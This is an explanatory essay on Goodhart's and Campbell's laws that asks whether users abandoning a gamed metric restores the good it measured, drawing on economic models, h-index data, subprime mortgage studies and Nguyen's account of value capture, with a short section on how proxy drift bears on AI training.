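# When Gamed Metrics Lose Their Meaning: Does Abandoning Them Restore What They Measured?

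## The claim that gaming a metric limits itself

Gaming a grade seems to become less rewarding as more people do it. An employer can learn something from an A if only a few students on the course get one. Once most students do, the employer learns very little from it and has good reason to look at something else, such as an interview or a sample of work. A student who can get an A without learning the material then gains less by doing so.

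The grade example suggests a hopeful general lesson, that gaming a metric limits itself because people stop relying on a gamed metric, which removes the reason to game it. The lesson would apply to credit scores, hospital waiting times and product reviews as much as to grades. Whether it holds depends on several steps that the grade example combines. It also depends on whether the goal is for employers to be able to identify good graduates again or for graduates to have learned something again.

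### The terms

The employer cares about the *underlying good*, which here is learning and in other cases might be skill, health or creditworthiness. Employers cannot see learning directly in the time they have to make a hiring decision, so they rely on a *proxy*, an observable measure that stands in for it. A proxy is a *signal* when someone infers the underlying good from it. The *user* of a signal is whoever relies on it to decide, such as an employer, a lender or a buyer. The *performer* is the person or institution being judged, who can act to raise the signal, and the *stakes* are how much the performer gains from a higher value.

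*Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the underlying good, and it need not involve fraud. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case from England in the 2000s, when the government set hospitals targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Even here, gaming is hard to separate from honest effort, since moving staff presumably got some emergency patients seen sooner, to the detriment of people waiting for an operation.

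The *informativeness* of a signal is the share of the variation in the underlying good that it lets a user predict. Suppose that twenty students in a hundred have mastered a course. If only those twenty get an A, an employer who hires at random among the A students always gets someone who knows the material. If eighty students get an A, including those twenty, the employer gets someone who knows the material one time in four.

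### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Most writing on the subject starts from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

The remark was about monetary policy in the early 1970s, when central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a measure of the quantity of money in the economy) that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of this, but the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates the banks had targeted. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart quotes a line attributed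 to the governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." He describes his own remark as a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the audit of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin and discussing examinations. In a point almost identical to the grade example, Strathern observed that the more everyone expects a good result, the worse the examination separates one candidate from another.

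Goodhart's entry treats his 1975 sentence and Strathern's as the same concept. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks that Strathern's version loses a good deal of the original, and he has a point. A statistical regularity is a relation between a proxy and what it stands for, while a measure is a single number. The 1975 sentence is a warning to people who steer by a proxy. It doesn't apply to a thermostat, which measures and targets the same temperature, or to a campaign against smallpox that counts infections. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, implies that both are using bad measures. It is also more absolute, since "ceases to be" leaves no room for a measure that gets somewhat worse but stays useful. But it fits grades better in one respect. Goodhart's pressure comes from an authority that wants control, whereas a student can target a grade that the university meant only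 as a record.

Gaming is also only one of the ways in which the relation between a metric and what it measures can break. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and only one of them requires a second party with goals of its own. The most basic can happen without any bad behaviour. Whoever selects for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the winners will on average be less good than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this, so a better signal brought in to replace a failed one would have the same problem.

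### The argument in five premises

Neither sentence goes on to what users do after a measure fails. The optimistic argument starts there, and it needs five premises.

1. Gaming destroys the signal's information. As more students get an A without the learning, an A predicts less.
2. Users notice. Employers find out that their A students are no better than the rest.
3. Users are free to drop the signal, or at least to *discount* it, that is, to give it less weight while still using it.
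4. A better signal is available, such as a work sample that candidates find harder to fake.
5. The new signal draws effort back to the underlying good. Students who now have to show that they can do the work set about learning to do it.

Goodhart's own example supports the argument quite well. The central banks saw that the old relationships had broken down. They could abandon the aggregates and had a better target available. As Davies notes, most of them now target the actual rate of inflation. Inflation targeting has its own problems, but not the one Goodhart encountered.

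But a statistical office can measure inflation fairly directly, whereas there is no monthly index of what graduates know. Davies concludes that targets "ought to target the thing that you care about", and thinks the phrase "teaching to the test" gets the problem backwards, because the failure is in not testing for the outcomes one wants. Thomas and Uminsky start from the opposite principle, that any metric is only a proxy for what one cares about. Smallpox infections are a counterexample, but the principle seems close to the truth for schools and hiring, where the advice to target the thing itself describes the difficulty without removing it.

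People can also notice that a metric is failing and not act on it. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities who have set a target often want to claim success, and may tolerate manipulation they can plainly see. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, calls it "lock-in" when systems keep using a proxy although nearly everyone in them knows what is wrong with it. The examples are standardized tests in schools and the journal impact factor (a citation average that committees use to judge researchers), both of which remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

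### What comes back

Suppose, though, that the first four premises all hold, so the old signal has failed, users have seen it fail, and they have moved to a better one. Users can then tell good performers from bad again, which is *recovery of information*. This does not show that performers again put their effort into the underlying good. That would be *recovery of the good*, which only the fifth premise establishes.

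An employer might give up on grades and test candidates on general reasoning instead. If scores mostly reflect abilities that candidates already had, students can do little to raise them and may not try. If practice helps, some students will practise puzzles. They will go back to the course only if the test draws on its content. The employer might be equally content in all three cases, because the test could predict who will do the job well whether or not anyone learned more.

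The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished the two kinds of damage in the 1970s. Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's, says that heavy use of a social indicator corrupts the indicator and also tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". When test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop showing how much pupils know, and the teaching gets worse as well. Repairing the indicator addresses the first kind of damage. The second can vary widely in size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) separates a weak form of the law from a strong one in which maximizing the measure harms the goal. If the gap between measure and goal follows a bell curve, only a very weak form appears. If extreme gaps are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scorers a higher score goes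 with less of the underlying good.

Goodhart himself later helped build a model in which users recover all the information but performers still waste effort. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician uses honest historical data to fit a formula that predicts an outcome, such as loan repayment, from people's characteristics. Once the statistician publishes the formula, the next group of people can read it and inflate the characteristics they report, though doing so takes effort.

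The simplest version has one characteristic, to which the formula gives a weight of β. A performer who inflates it by an amount *a* gains β*a* in predicted outcome but loses *ca*²/2 from manipulating, where *c* measures how difficult manipulation is. The best choice is therefore *a* = β/*c*, which raises every prediction by β²/*c*. A naive user overestimates everyone's outcome by that amount. A user who anticipates the manipulation subtracts β²/*c* from the formula's constant term, which makes the predictions exactly as good as they would have been on honest data.

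Suppose β = 2 and *c* = 4. Each performer inflates the characteristic by half a unit, which adds one point to the prediction but takes half a point from the performer's payoff. The user then subtracts the added point from everyone's prediction. Every performer ends up half a point worse off than if nobody had inflated, but none can profitably stop alone, because an honest performer would save half a point and still lose the full point the user subtracts. Hennessy and Goodhart describe the result as an economy stuck with "wasteful data manipulation despite the manipulation being futile".

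Nothing in this economy would start the correction the optimist expects. The signal predicts well, so users have no reason to look for another. Hennessy and Goodhart also show that because users don't bear the cost of manipulation, they put more weight on manipulable data than a planner who counted that cost would. One simplification in the model is that everyone faces the same known cost of manipulation. Where costs differ from person to person, users can no longer correct for manipulation by subtracting a single number. Another is that true characteristics are fixed, so the model captures the money wasted on manipulation but not any learning neglected as a result, since nobody in it could have spent the half point on study.

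Braganza's simulation does let effort move between proxy and goal. A hundred agents compete on a proxy, the practices of successful agents spread, and the agents also care to some degree about the shared goal. Over the long run the population drifts toward the proxy and then settles. How far it drifts depends mainly on how closely the proxy tracks the goal and how much the agents value the goal for its own sake. In the main version of the model, stronger competition speeds up the drift but leaves its end point about the same. If that is roughly right, the fifth premise is sometimes true. Replacing a metric should shift some effort back toward the goal if the new metric tracks the goal more closely, but otherwise the population should end up drifting just as far.

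### Why it matters for AI, and who defends it

The argument matters in the debate about AI risk because it is a reply to a fear described by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that society drifts slowly toward whatever it can measure. *Proxy drift*, the gradual movement of effort away from the underlying good toward the measure, is an old problem, but there are reasons to expect AI to make it worse. Developers train deep learning systems by adjusting them to minimize a numerical loss, and Thomas and Uminsky point out that this makes the measure the target by definition. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage depends on how much optimizing power is applied to the proxy.

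If all five premises hold, the drift limits itself. Whenever a proxy stopped tracking what people wanted, they would notice and switch to another, and effort would shift accordingly. If only the first four hold, people could tell which schools, news sources or AI advisers were good, but might still have fewer good ones to choose from every year.

A search found nobody who defends the whole argument, so the five premises are a reconstruction. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest on the AI side. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano, Hanson appeals to the economics of agency, which studies what goes wrong when people pay others to act for them. Hanson argues that economists in this field typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find limited losses, and that they have not found that smarter agents make worse servants. A twelve-year-old monarch, for example,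 is not obviously better off with stupider ministers. But this argument is about how much people lose, and it does not depend on signals failing and dropping out of use. Hanson also lists what makes agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate. Those are roughly the conditions under which users would fail to notice gaming or would have no alternative.

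John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, are optimistic in a different and more modest way. Their cases include rat catchers who were paid for each tail and seem to have released the tailless rats to breed. In an account of the work for the University of Bonn (2023), the team accepts that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from its goal, but denies that this must make the proxy useless. Much of their research concerns what limits the failure. On this view, a gamed metric often remains partly informative, which helps people who rely on it but weakens an argument that needs them to abandon it.

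*What grade inflation panics miss about the real value of higher education*, an article on the British university policy site Wonkhe, comes closest to the optimistic argument about grades. It argues that if the simple ranking of graduates disappeared, employers would still want to tell them apart, so everyone would have to talk about what students can actually do. The resulting signal would be "more varied, more human, and more honest". But the article starts with the ranking already gone and does not show employers abandoning it. It expects them to resent losing a convenient shorthand whose accuracy they have complained about for years.

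## When gaming destroys a signal's information

Users learn about performers from the differences between scores, so gaming can raise every score in a population and leave the signal's information intact. Whether gaming destroys that information depends on how it changes those differences. The optimistic argument relies on the premise that gaming does destroy it, because otherwise users would have no reason to look for another signal.

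### Equal gaming, with and without a ceiling

Suppose four students would honestly score 50, 65, 85 and 95 on an exam, and each finds a way to add 20 points. If marks have no upper limit, the scores become 70, 85, 105 and 115. An employer who still uses last year's cut-off of 70 will accept the two weaker students by mistake, but one who compares the four with one another doesn't need to know about the gaming, since the order and the gaps are unchanged. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) finds, as Hennessy and Goodhart do, that the user can subtract the gaming when all performers are equally able to game.

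If the exam stops at 100, the scores are 70, 85, 100 and 100. Subtracting 20 still recovers the first two, but no correction can separate the two best students. An employer who only wants to avoid the weakest candidates loses nothing by this, while a doctoral programme looking for the single best one loses a great deal. (Bunching at the top isn't proof of gaming. It would also appear if everyone had really learned more.)

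A ceiling can even destroy all the information. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) includes a small model of this, which can be restated in terms of grades. Of 100 students, 20 have mastered a course and get an A. The other 80 can also get an A by gaming, which lowers their utility by 0.1. Every student wants the employer to assign a high probability, between 0 and 1, to their having mastered the course.

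An employer who took grades at face value would assign 1 to every A student and 0 to everyone else, so all eighty would game. Once everyone has an A, a sensible employer assigns everyone 0.2. The gaming continues because a student without an A would reveal that they hadn't mastered the course and get 0, and 0.2 is still more than the 0.1 a student loses by gaming. The employer understands the situation but learns nothing from the grade, so the first premise is true in this case.

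### Unequal gaming

Performers are rarely equally good at gaming. Some students can pay for a tutor who knows the exam, and some website owners know a lot about search engines. So a user who sees a high score can't tell a good performer who gamed a little from a worse one who gamed a lot.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem with people who differ in two traits. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their gaming ability is how easily they can push that action higher. The score reflects both. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

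Unequal gaming does no harm when better performers also find it easier to raise their scores. They then raise them further, as in Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal, and users can still tell who is better. Information is lost when equally good people differ in gaming skill. In practice, better performers may be more or less skilled at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that students from richer families tend to have both better schooling and better test preparation, which reduces the loss of information. But sellers who pay for fake reviews may also be the ones who sell lower-quality products.

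A worked example shows how much information survives when the two traits are unrelated. Let

score = quality + noise + gaming,

where quality has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.25. Users estimate a performer's quality by multiplying the score by a weight *b* and adding a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. Each point of gaming therefore raises the estimate by *b*. If *a* points of gaming cost a performer of skill *k* an amount *a*²/2*k*, the performer's best choice is to game by *k* times *b*. Skill has a variance of 4.

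Without gaming, the best weight is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, or 1/1.25 = 0.8. Because quality has a variance of 1, 0.8 is also the score's informativeness, meaning that the score predicts 80% of the variation in quality. Gaming adds 4*b*² to the variance of the score, which lowers the best weight to 1/(1.25 + 4*b*²).

Users who don't expect gaming will start by giving the score a weight of 0.8. Performers respond by gaming it, which raises its variance to 3.81 and lowers its informativeness to 0.26. These users would do better to ignore the score and guess that everyone is average, which would reduce their mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimated and true quality) from about 1.84 to 1.

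Suppose they now look at the new data and cut the weight to 0.26. Performers then game much less, which makes the score more reliable, and the next round of data supports a weight of 0.66. After that come 0.34, 0.59 and 0.38, and the swings slowly die out at the weight that is right for the gaming it causes. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. It solves

*b*(1.25 + 4*b*²) = 1,

which gives *b* ≈ 0.47.

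At that point the score predicts 47% of the variation in quality, compared with 80% without gaming. This loss is serious, but discounting limits it, and the score remains informative. The weight can't fall to zero, because if users ignored the score, nobody would bother to game it. It would then predict 80% of the variation again, and users would have good reason to use it. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their own model, which has no noise term, a weight of zero is also never a fixed point. So users who follow the data will discount a gamed signal of this kind and keep using it, though they might still drop it if collecting it took money or effort, or if they had a better one.

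The balance shifts as the stakes rise. If performers care three times as much about the estimate, each games by 3*kb*, and the equation becomes *b*(1.25 + 36*b*²) = 1. The table gives the solutions for several levels of stakes.

| Stakes | Weight on the score (and its informativeness) | Gaming per unit of skill | Share of score variation due to gaming skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
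| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.89 | 96% |

Tripling the stakes cuts the weight by a little under half, yet performers still game about 70% more. Discounting slows the growth of gaming but never reverses it. At stakes of 3, the score is already much better evidence of gaming skill than of quality, and at 100 it is close to useless as evidence of quality. The truth of the first premise is therefore a matter of degree, and it holds best for high-stakes signals.

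High stakes can also keep users from reaching the fixed point. Users who re-estimate the weight from the latest data eventually settle at 0.47 when stakes are 1, but at stakes of 3 they end up alternating between weights of about 0.75 and about 0.05. The higher weight causes so much gaming that they nearly abandon the score, and the lower weight makes the score so clean that they trust it again. Users who moved only part of the way to the new estimate each time would avoid this cycle. Still, the cycle is a version of the optimist's correction in which users keep returning to the same signal.

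Gaming skill is sometimes valuable to the user, although all of this assumes it isn't. For example, someone who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. Suppose that what the user wants to predict is a weighted mix of gaming skill and the natural action. In the version without noise, with stakes of 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a threshold of about 0.38 for the weight on gaming skill. Above that threshold, users gain by relying on the score more than they would at the fixed point.

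### Why users rely on a gamed signal too much

If users care only about quality, the fixed point makes the best use of the data they have. But their reliance on the score affects those data, so they could do better by committing to a rule in advance. The main result of Frankel and Kartik's paper on manipulable data is that this rule should put less weight on the score than the data seem to justify.

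In the worked example with stakes of 1, the best weight to commit to is about 0.40, which gives a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with 0.53 at the fixed point. Because 0.47 is already the best weight for the existing data, a small cut from it adds almost no error, while the resulting reduction in gaming lowers the error roughly in proportion to the cut.

A shared weight of 0.40 is hard to maintain. When everyone uses it, there is less gaming and the score is more reliable, so the data then support a weight of 0.53. A single user who quietly switched to 0.53 would reduce their own error to 0.47, but if all users switched, performers would game more, and everyone would drift back to a weight of 0.47 and an error of 0.53. One small user can't start the improvement alone either, because moving from 0.47 to 0.40 while the rest stayed put would leave gaming unchanged and raise that user's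 error to 0.54.

This is why users who respond to the data independently rely too much on a gamed signal. They would all benefit from relying on it less, but each user who holds back bears the disadvantage of doing so and gets almost none of the benefit. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks if it makes less than full use of credit data, and that the same is true of colleges and admission tests. Google is in a better position with search rankings because websites adjust to its algorithm in particular. Frankel and Kartik extrapolate that admissions will be less accurate the more competitive the college sector is.

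*Muddled Information* describes a related side effect, in which showing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for the existing ones. In the example, adding a second user identical to the first doubles the stakes, and the score's informativeness falls from 0.47 to 0.33 for both. If one of the two then leaves, the score becomes more informative for the other. Each departure therefore gives the remaining users less reason to leave, which counts against the idea that users will desert a failed signal.

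In the worked example, gaming raises the error from 0.20 to 0.53, and the best commitment lowers it by only 0.03. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be far larger when good performers are reliably bad at gaming. In that case, for some values of the other parameters, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best commitment is nearly perfect.

The A students are an extreme case too. The employer could promise to assign 0.28 to students with an A and 0.18 to the rest, a gap of only 0.1. Gaming would no longer be worth the effort, so only the twenty students who had mastered the course would get an A. The employer would then know who they were but would have to keep treating them as if there were a 72% chance that they had learned nothing. Even so, the mean squared error would be 0.13, compared with 0.16 when everyone has an A. Few employers seem likely to keep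 such a promise.

Ball proposes getting around the problem by letting someone else make the commitment. A credit-scoring company sees many features of a borrower and gives the lender only one combined score. The company can underweight some features, to make gaming them less worthwhile, and overweight others so that the score is still right on average. A lender who saw all the features would want to correct the weights, but can't do so from the score alone. People can game their credit utilization rate, for example, by spreading their spending over several cards, which lowers the rate without making them any less likely to default. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving relatively more weight to the length of a person's credit history if that is harder to manipulate.

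Ball cites some evidence that this kind of foresight works: in a field experiment, a rule designed with manipulation in mind outperformed one trained without it. But the problem persists in credit scoring. Ball quotes Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, who said in 2017 that the models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically" because people were working so hard on their scores. Zandi's impression doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the scores had lost.

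### Signal jamming

Economists call it signal jamming when people secretly try to distort a signal but its users see through the attempt, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The standard example is Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which neither a young worker nor employers know how talented the worker is. Employers judge talent by output, which also depends on effort and luck, so the worker puts in extra effort to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so a worker who stopped would only look less talented.

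Jeremy Stein's 1989 model of the stock market is closer to pure gaming than Holmström's, in which the extra effort at least produces something. In Stein's model, managers who care about today's share price give up larger future earnings to raise this year's, for instance by putting off a worthwhile investment. Investors know this and price the shares accordingly, which penalizes any manager who refuses to do it.

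The worked example becomes signal jamming if everyone has the same gaming skill, say 4. Everyone then games by 3.2 points, which adds nothing to the variance of the score, so the right weight is 0.8 and the score still predicts 80% of the variation in quality. If skill instead varies as before, with the same average of 4, users give the score a weight of 0.47 and the average amount of gaming is 1.9 points.

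Users discount a score only when it loses accuracy, so gaming is heaviest where it does the least damage to the information. According to the optimistic argument, heavy gaming should drive users away, but users can't tell from the amount of gaming alone whether to stop using the score.

### How good the top scorers are

A signal's informativeness is an average over everyone with a score, but many users only care about the top scores. A university admits its best applicants, and a shopper looks at the highest-rated products. A signal can be informative overall but uninformative among the top scores, or the reverse.

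In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a measure as the goal plus the gap between measure and goal. They set out four possibilities for what happens among those above a cut-off as the cut-off rises without limit.

| Form | What happens as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal rises to its maximum |
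| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign form appears when both the goal and the gap follow bell curves. In the worked example without gaming, the score predicts 80% of the variation in quality across the whole population but only about 28% among the top 1% of scorers, so rank within that group is a much weaker guide to quality. The group's average quality is still about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the true top 1%. A university could safely admit the whole group but would be unwise to award a prize to the top scorer. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the result also holds when the goal and the gap are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the gap.

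The other forms depend on how common extreme gaps are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gap follows an exponential distribution, whose extremes are more common than a bell curve's. Raising the cut-off selects better performers up to a point, after which it selects only for larger gaps and average quality stops rising. The measure is then useless for further selection, though using it does no harm.

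If the gap instead follows a power law, under which enormous values are rare but not negligible, further selection does harm. A weak performer needs a larger gap than a strong one to clear a high cut-off. Under a power law, the larger the gap needed, the more the gaps that are large enough tend to exceed it. Weak performers who clear the cut-off therefore tend to clear it by more, so among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of those selected falls until it is no better than the whole population's.

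The paper derives a rough rule for how selective a user can be in such cases. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to gaps with very heavy tails, and there is no such limit with bell curves. But a user who knows only the overall correlation can't tell which case applies.

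The two papers use the word "strong" somewhat differently. In the earlier one, the strong form is a negative correlation among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the goal itself falls to its minimum. Their example requires the gap to depend on the goal, with low-quality performers tending to have the largest gaps. When the gap has a shape parameter of 3, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the average quality of those above it to about a quarter of its previous value. Surprisingly, thinner tails make this worse. With a shape parameter of 4, the same doubling reduces quality to an eighth.

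Neither paper models performers who choose the gap, but gaming is one of the things that shapes it. If performers differ only moderately in gaming skill, the top scorers will include some skilled gamers but still be good on the whole. If a few sellers can buy reviews by the thousand, they can fill the top of the list on their own. And if those sellers also have the worst products, as Frankel and Kartik's remark about cutting corners suggests they might, a shopper would do better to pick a product at random than to buy the highest-rated one.

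## Whether users notice a failing signal and can drop it

A shopper who buys the highest-rated product and finds that it doesn't work learns something the ratings didn't show. Users can discover that a signal has failed only by comparing it with the underlying good, or with other evidence that performers haven't gamed in the same way. Signs of gaming aren't enough, since heavy gaming can leave a signal's information intact.

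The comparison also has to come soon enough to be useful. A diner can judge a restaurant within the hour, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay. Users tend to see only part of the evidence. An employer who hires only A students never learns how the B students would have done, so grades could become useless without the employer seeing any obvious sign of it.

### The h-index

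A scientist has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each, and they don't have 31 papers with at least 31. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in decisions about jobs and grants. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) checked the measure against awards such as Nobel Prizes and membership of the US National Academies.

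They took 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by the number of awards they had won, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of people in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Without ties, a τ of 0.34 would mean that the rankings agreed on 67% of pairs.

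In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting which scientists would have the most awards five years later.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists had an average of 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, largely because big research consortia name every member on every paper. Each member gets full credit for the citations. But the h-index's decline persisted when they left out everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so the consortia seem to be an extreme case of a wider change.

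A simple correction called h-frac works much better. It divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, so a paper with 1,000 citations and 500 authors gives each author credit for two citations. Its average τ rose slightly over the same thirty years, from 0.28 to 0.32.

It isn't clear how much of this was gaming. Some author lists are padded, but large experiments do need many people, and the study can't separate the two. The figure of zero may also be partly due to the sample. Koltun and Hafner chose their researchers by total citations as of 2020, which favours members of large consortia, and a signal is usually less informative among top scorers than in the whole population. A hiring committee might still learn something from an ordinary applicant's h-index.

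Still, the index did lose information, and two researchers at Intel, Koltun and Hafner, documented the loss about ten years after the decline in physics began. The remedy had been proposed before that decline. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in 1981 for dividing credit among authors, and Leo Egghe defined the fractional index in 2008. Yet when Koltun and Hafner wrote, none of the many alternatives had replaced the original index.

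Most of the reasons they give for its survival concern convenience. It is a single number, easy to interpret and usable at any stage of a career. A department that dropped it on its own would also face funders who still used it, much as Princeton was alone when it tried to grade more strictly.

### Mortgage defaults

Lenders get much clearer feedback than hiring committees because they can see whether a borrower keeps up the payments. Even so, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) found in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that models of mortgage default were badly wrong for years before the financial crisis. They studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, using American loans issued between 1997 and 2006.

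Over this period, lenders increasingly sold the loans to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors could see "hard" information, such as a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the house's value). They couldn't verify "soft" information, such as a loan officer's sense that the borrower might soon lose their job or that the appraiser had overvalued the house.

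Collecting soft information takes time, but it is worthwhile for a lender that keeps the loan and would bear the loss. If the lender instead sells the loan to investors who pay a price that assumes careful screening, it can skip the screening, lend to worse borrowers with the same credit scores and collect the same price. Investors who anticipate this will pay less, but then nobody is paying for screening. The average borrower with a given score gets worse even if no borrower has manipulated the score.

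Here the lenders are the performers and the investors are the users. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say that lenders have an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when other information suggests a worse borrower.

The interest rates fit this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using the other information they had.

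Rajan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict how often later loans would default within two years. For loans issued in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. As a check, they ran a similar test on poorly documented loans within the earlier period, and the average error was close to zero.

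Falling house prices also caused defaults, but they can't explain the errors for loans issued up to 2004, because prices kept rising for the next two years. They do help explain the errors for later loans. In a version of the model refitted every year, accounting for house prices cut the average error for 2006 loans from 15.1 percentage points to 6.1.

The study also examines whether borrowers had gamed their credit scores. Anyone who inflated a score to get a loan should have seen it fall soon afterwards. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model did worst on those with low scores. But some of the hard information was false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that mortgage sellers had misstated borrowers' home equity in 7–14% of loans, and that these loans defaulted 70% more often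 than similar ones.

Refitting the model every year reduced the average error for 2005 loans from 14.7 percentage points to 8.3, before any allowance for house prices. But a lender in 2005 could not have fitted this model, because it used the two-year default record of loans made in 2004, which was not complete until 2006. A lender who wanted complete two-year records would have had to rely on loans from 2003 or earlier, when less of the market was securitized. If a signal keeps getting worse, users who learn only from completed outcomes will always lag behind its decline.

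The rating agency Standard & Poor's was much slower to react. It didn't adjust its default model until November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%. The errors had begun with loans issued in 2001, whose two-year records were complete by the end of 2003.

Some investors seem to have done better. *Securitization and Loan Performance*, a study of one large mortgage bank, also found that the bank screened loans less carefully if it was likely to sell them. But the loans it kept turned out worse than the ones it sold, mostly because new information appeared between making a loan and selling it, which investors could use to avoid the bad ones. These investors had this information and their own money at risk, and their behavior roughly fits the optimistic argument about users.

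### Users who come to care about the score

The users discussed so far want to know about the underlying good but have trouble finding out. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with people who stop wanting to know. Nguyen uses the title term for cases in which someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, such as a metric, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions.

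One of Nguyen's examples is a couple who turned down the opera and cancelled dinners on a holiday with friends because they hadn't met the daily step goals on their fitness trackers. A person can count steps without value capture if they use the count as a handy proxy for health, ask after a few months whether they feel any better, and switch to something else if they don't. The second premise depends on this kind of check. But someone whose goal has become a higher step count has no reason to check, and wouldn't be bothered to learn that steps had stopped tracking health.

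Nguyen also describes a subtler form, "application capture", in which people keep their old values in the abstract but apply them using the metric. An academic might sincerely say that they care about truth and understanding, then judge an article's success by its citations and the journal's rank. They would presumably agree to abandon citation counts that no longer tracked understanding, but if they judge understanding by those counts, they would never notice that this had happened.

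Nguyen's main case is the *US News & World Report* law school ranking. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools and their applicants responded to it. Before the ranking, applicants learned about a school's mission, visited the school or talked to people there, and many had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them.

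Some of this is prudent, as Nguyen accepts, because employers care about the rankings too. The evidence about applicants also comes from online discussions, whose participants may care more about rankings than most applicants do. Still, it is plausible that many applicants used the rankings to avoid the difficult question of what they wanted.

The best reply is that value capture never affects everyone. Outsiders and newcomers still judge by the old standard. A client whose lawyer botched a contract will be unhappy however highly the lawyer's law school is ranked, and a new doctoral student may still be in the field to find things out. If enough of these people complain, insiders will have to listen.

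Captured people may not lose the standard completely, either. *The Score*, Nguyen's 2026 book on the same subject, starts with Nguyen's own experience. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, Nguyen picked up an obsession with journal rankings from how other philosophers talked, and became so bored with the resulting work that quitting philosophy after ten years seemed likely. The boredom was a sign of failure that no ranking could have provided, and Nguyen then gave up on the metrics and followed personal curiosity instead.

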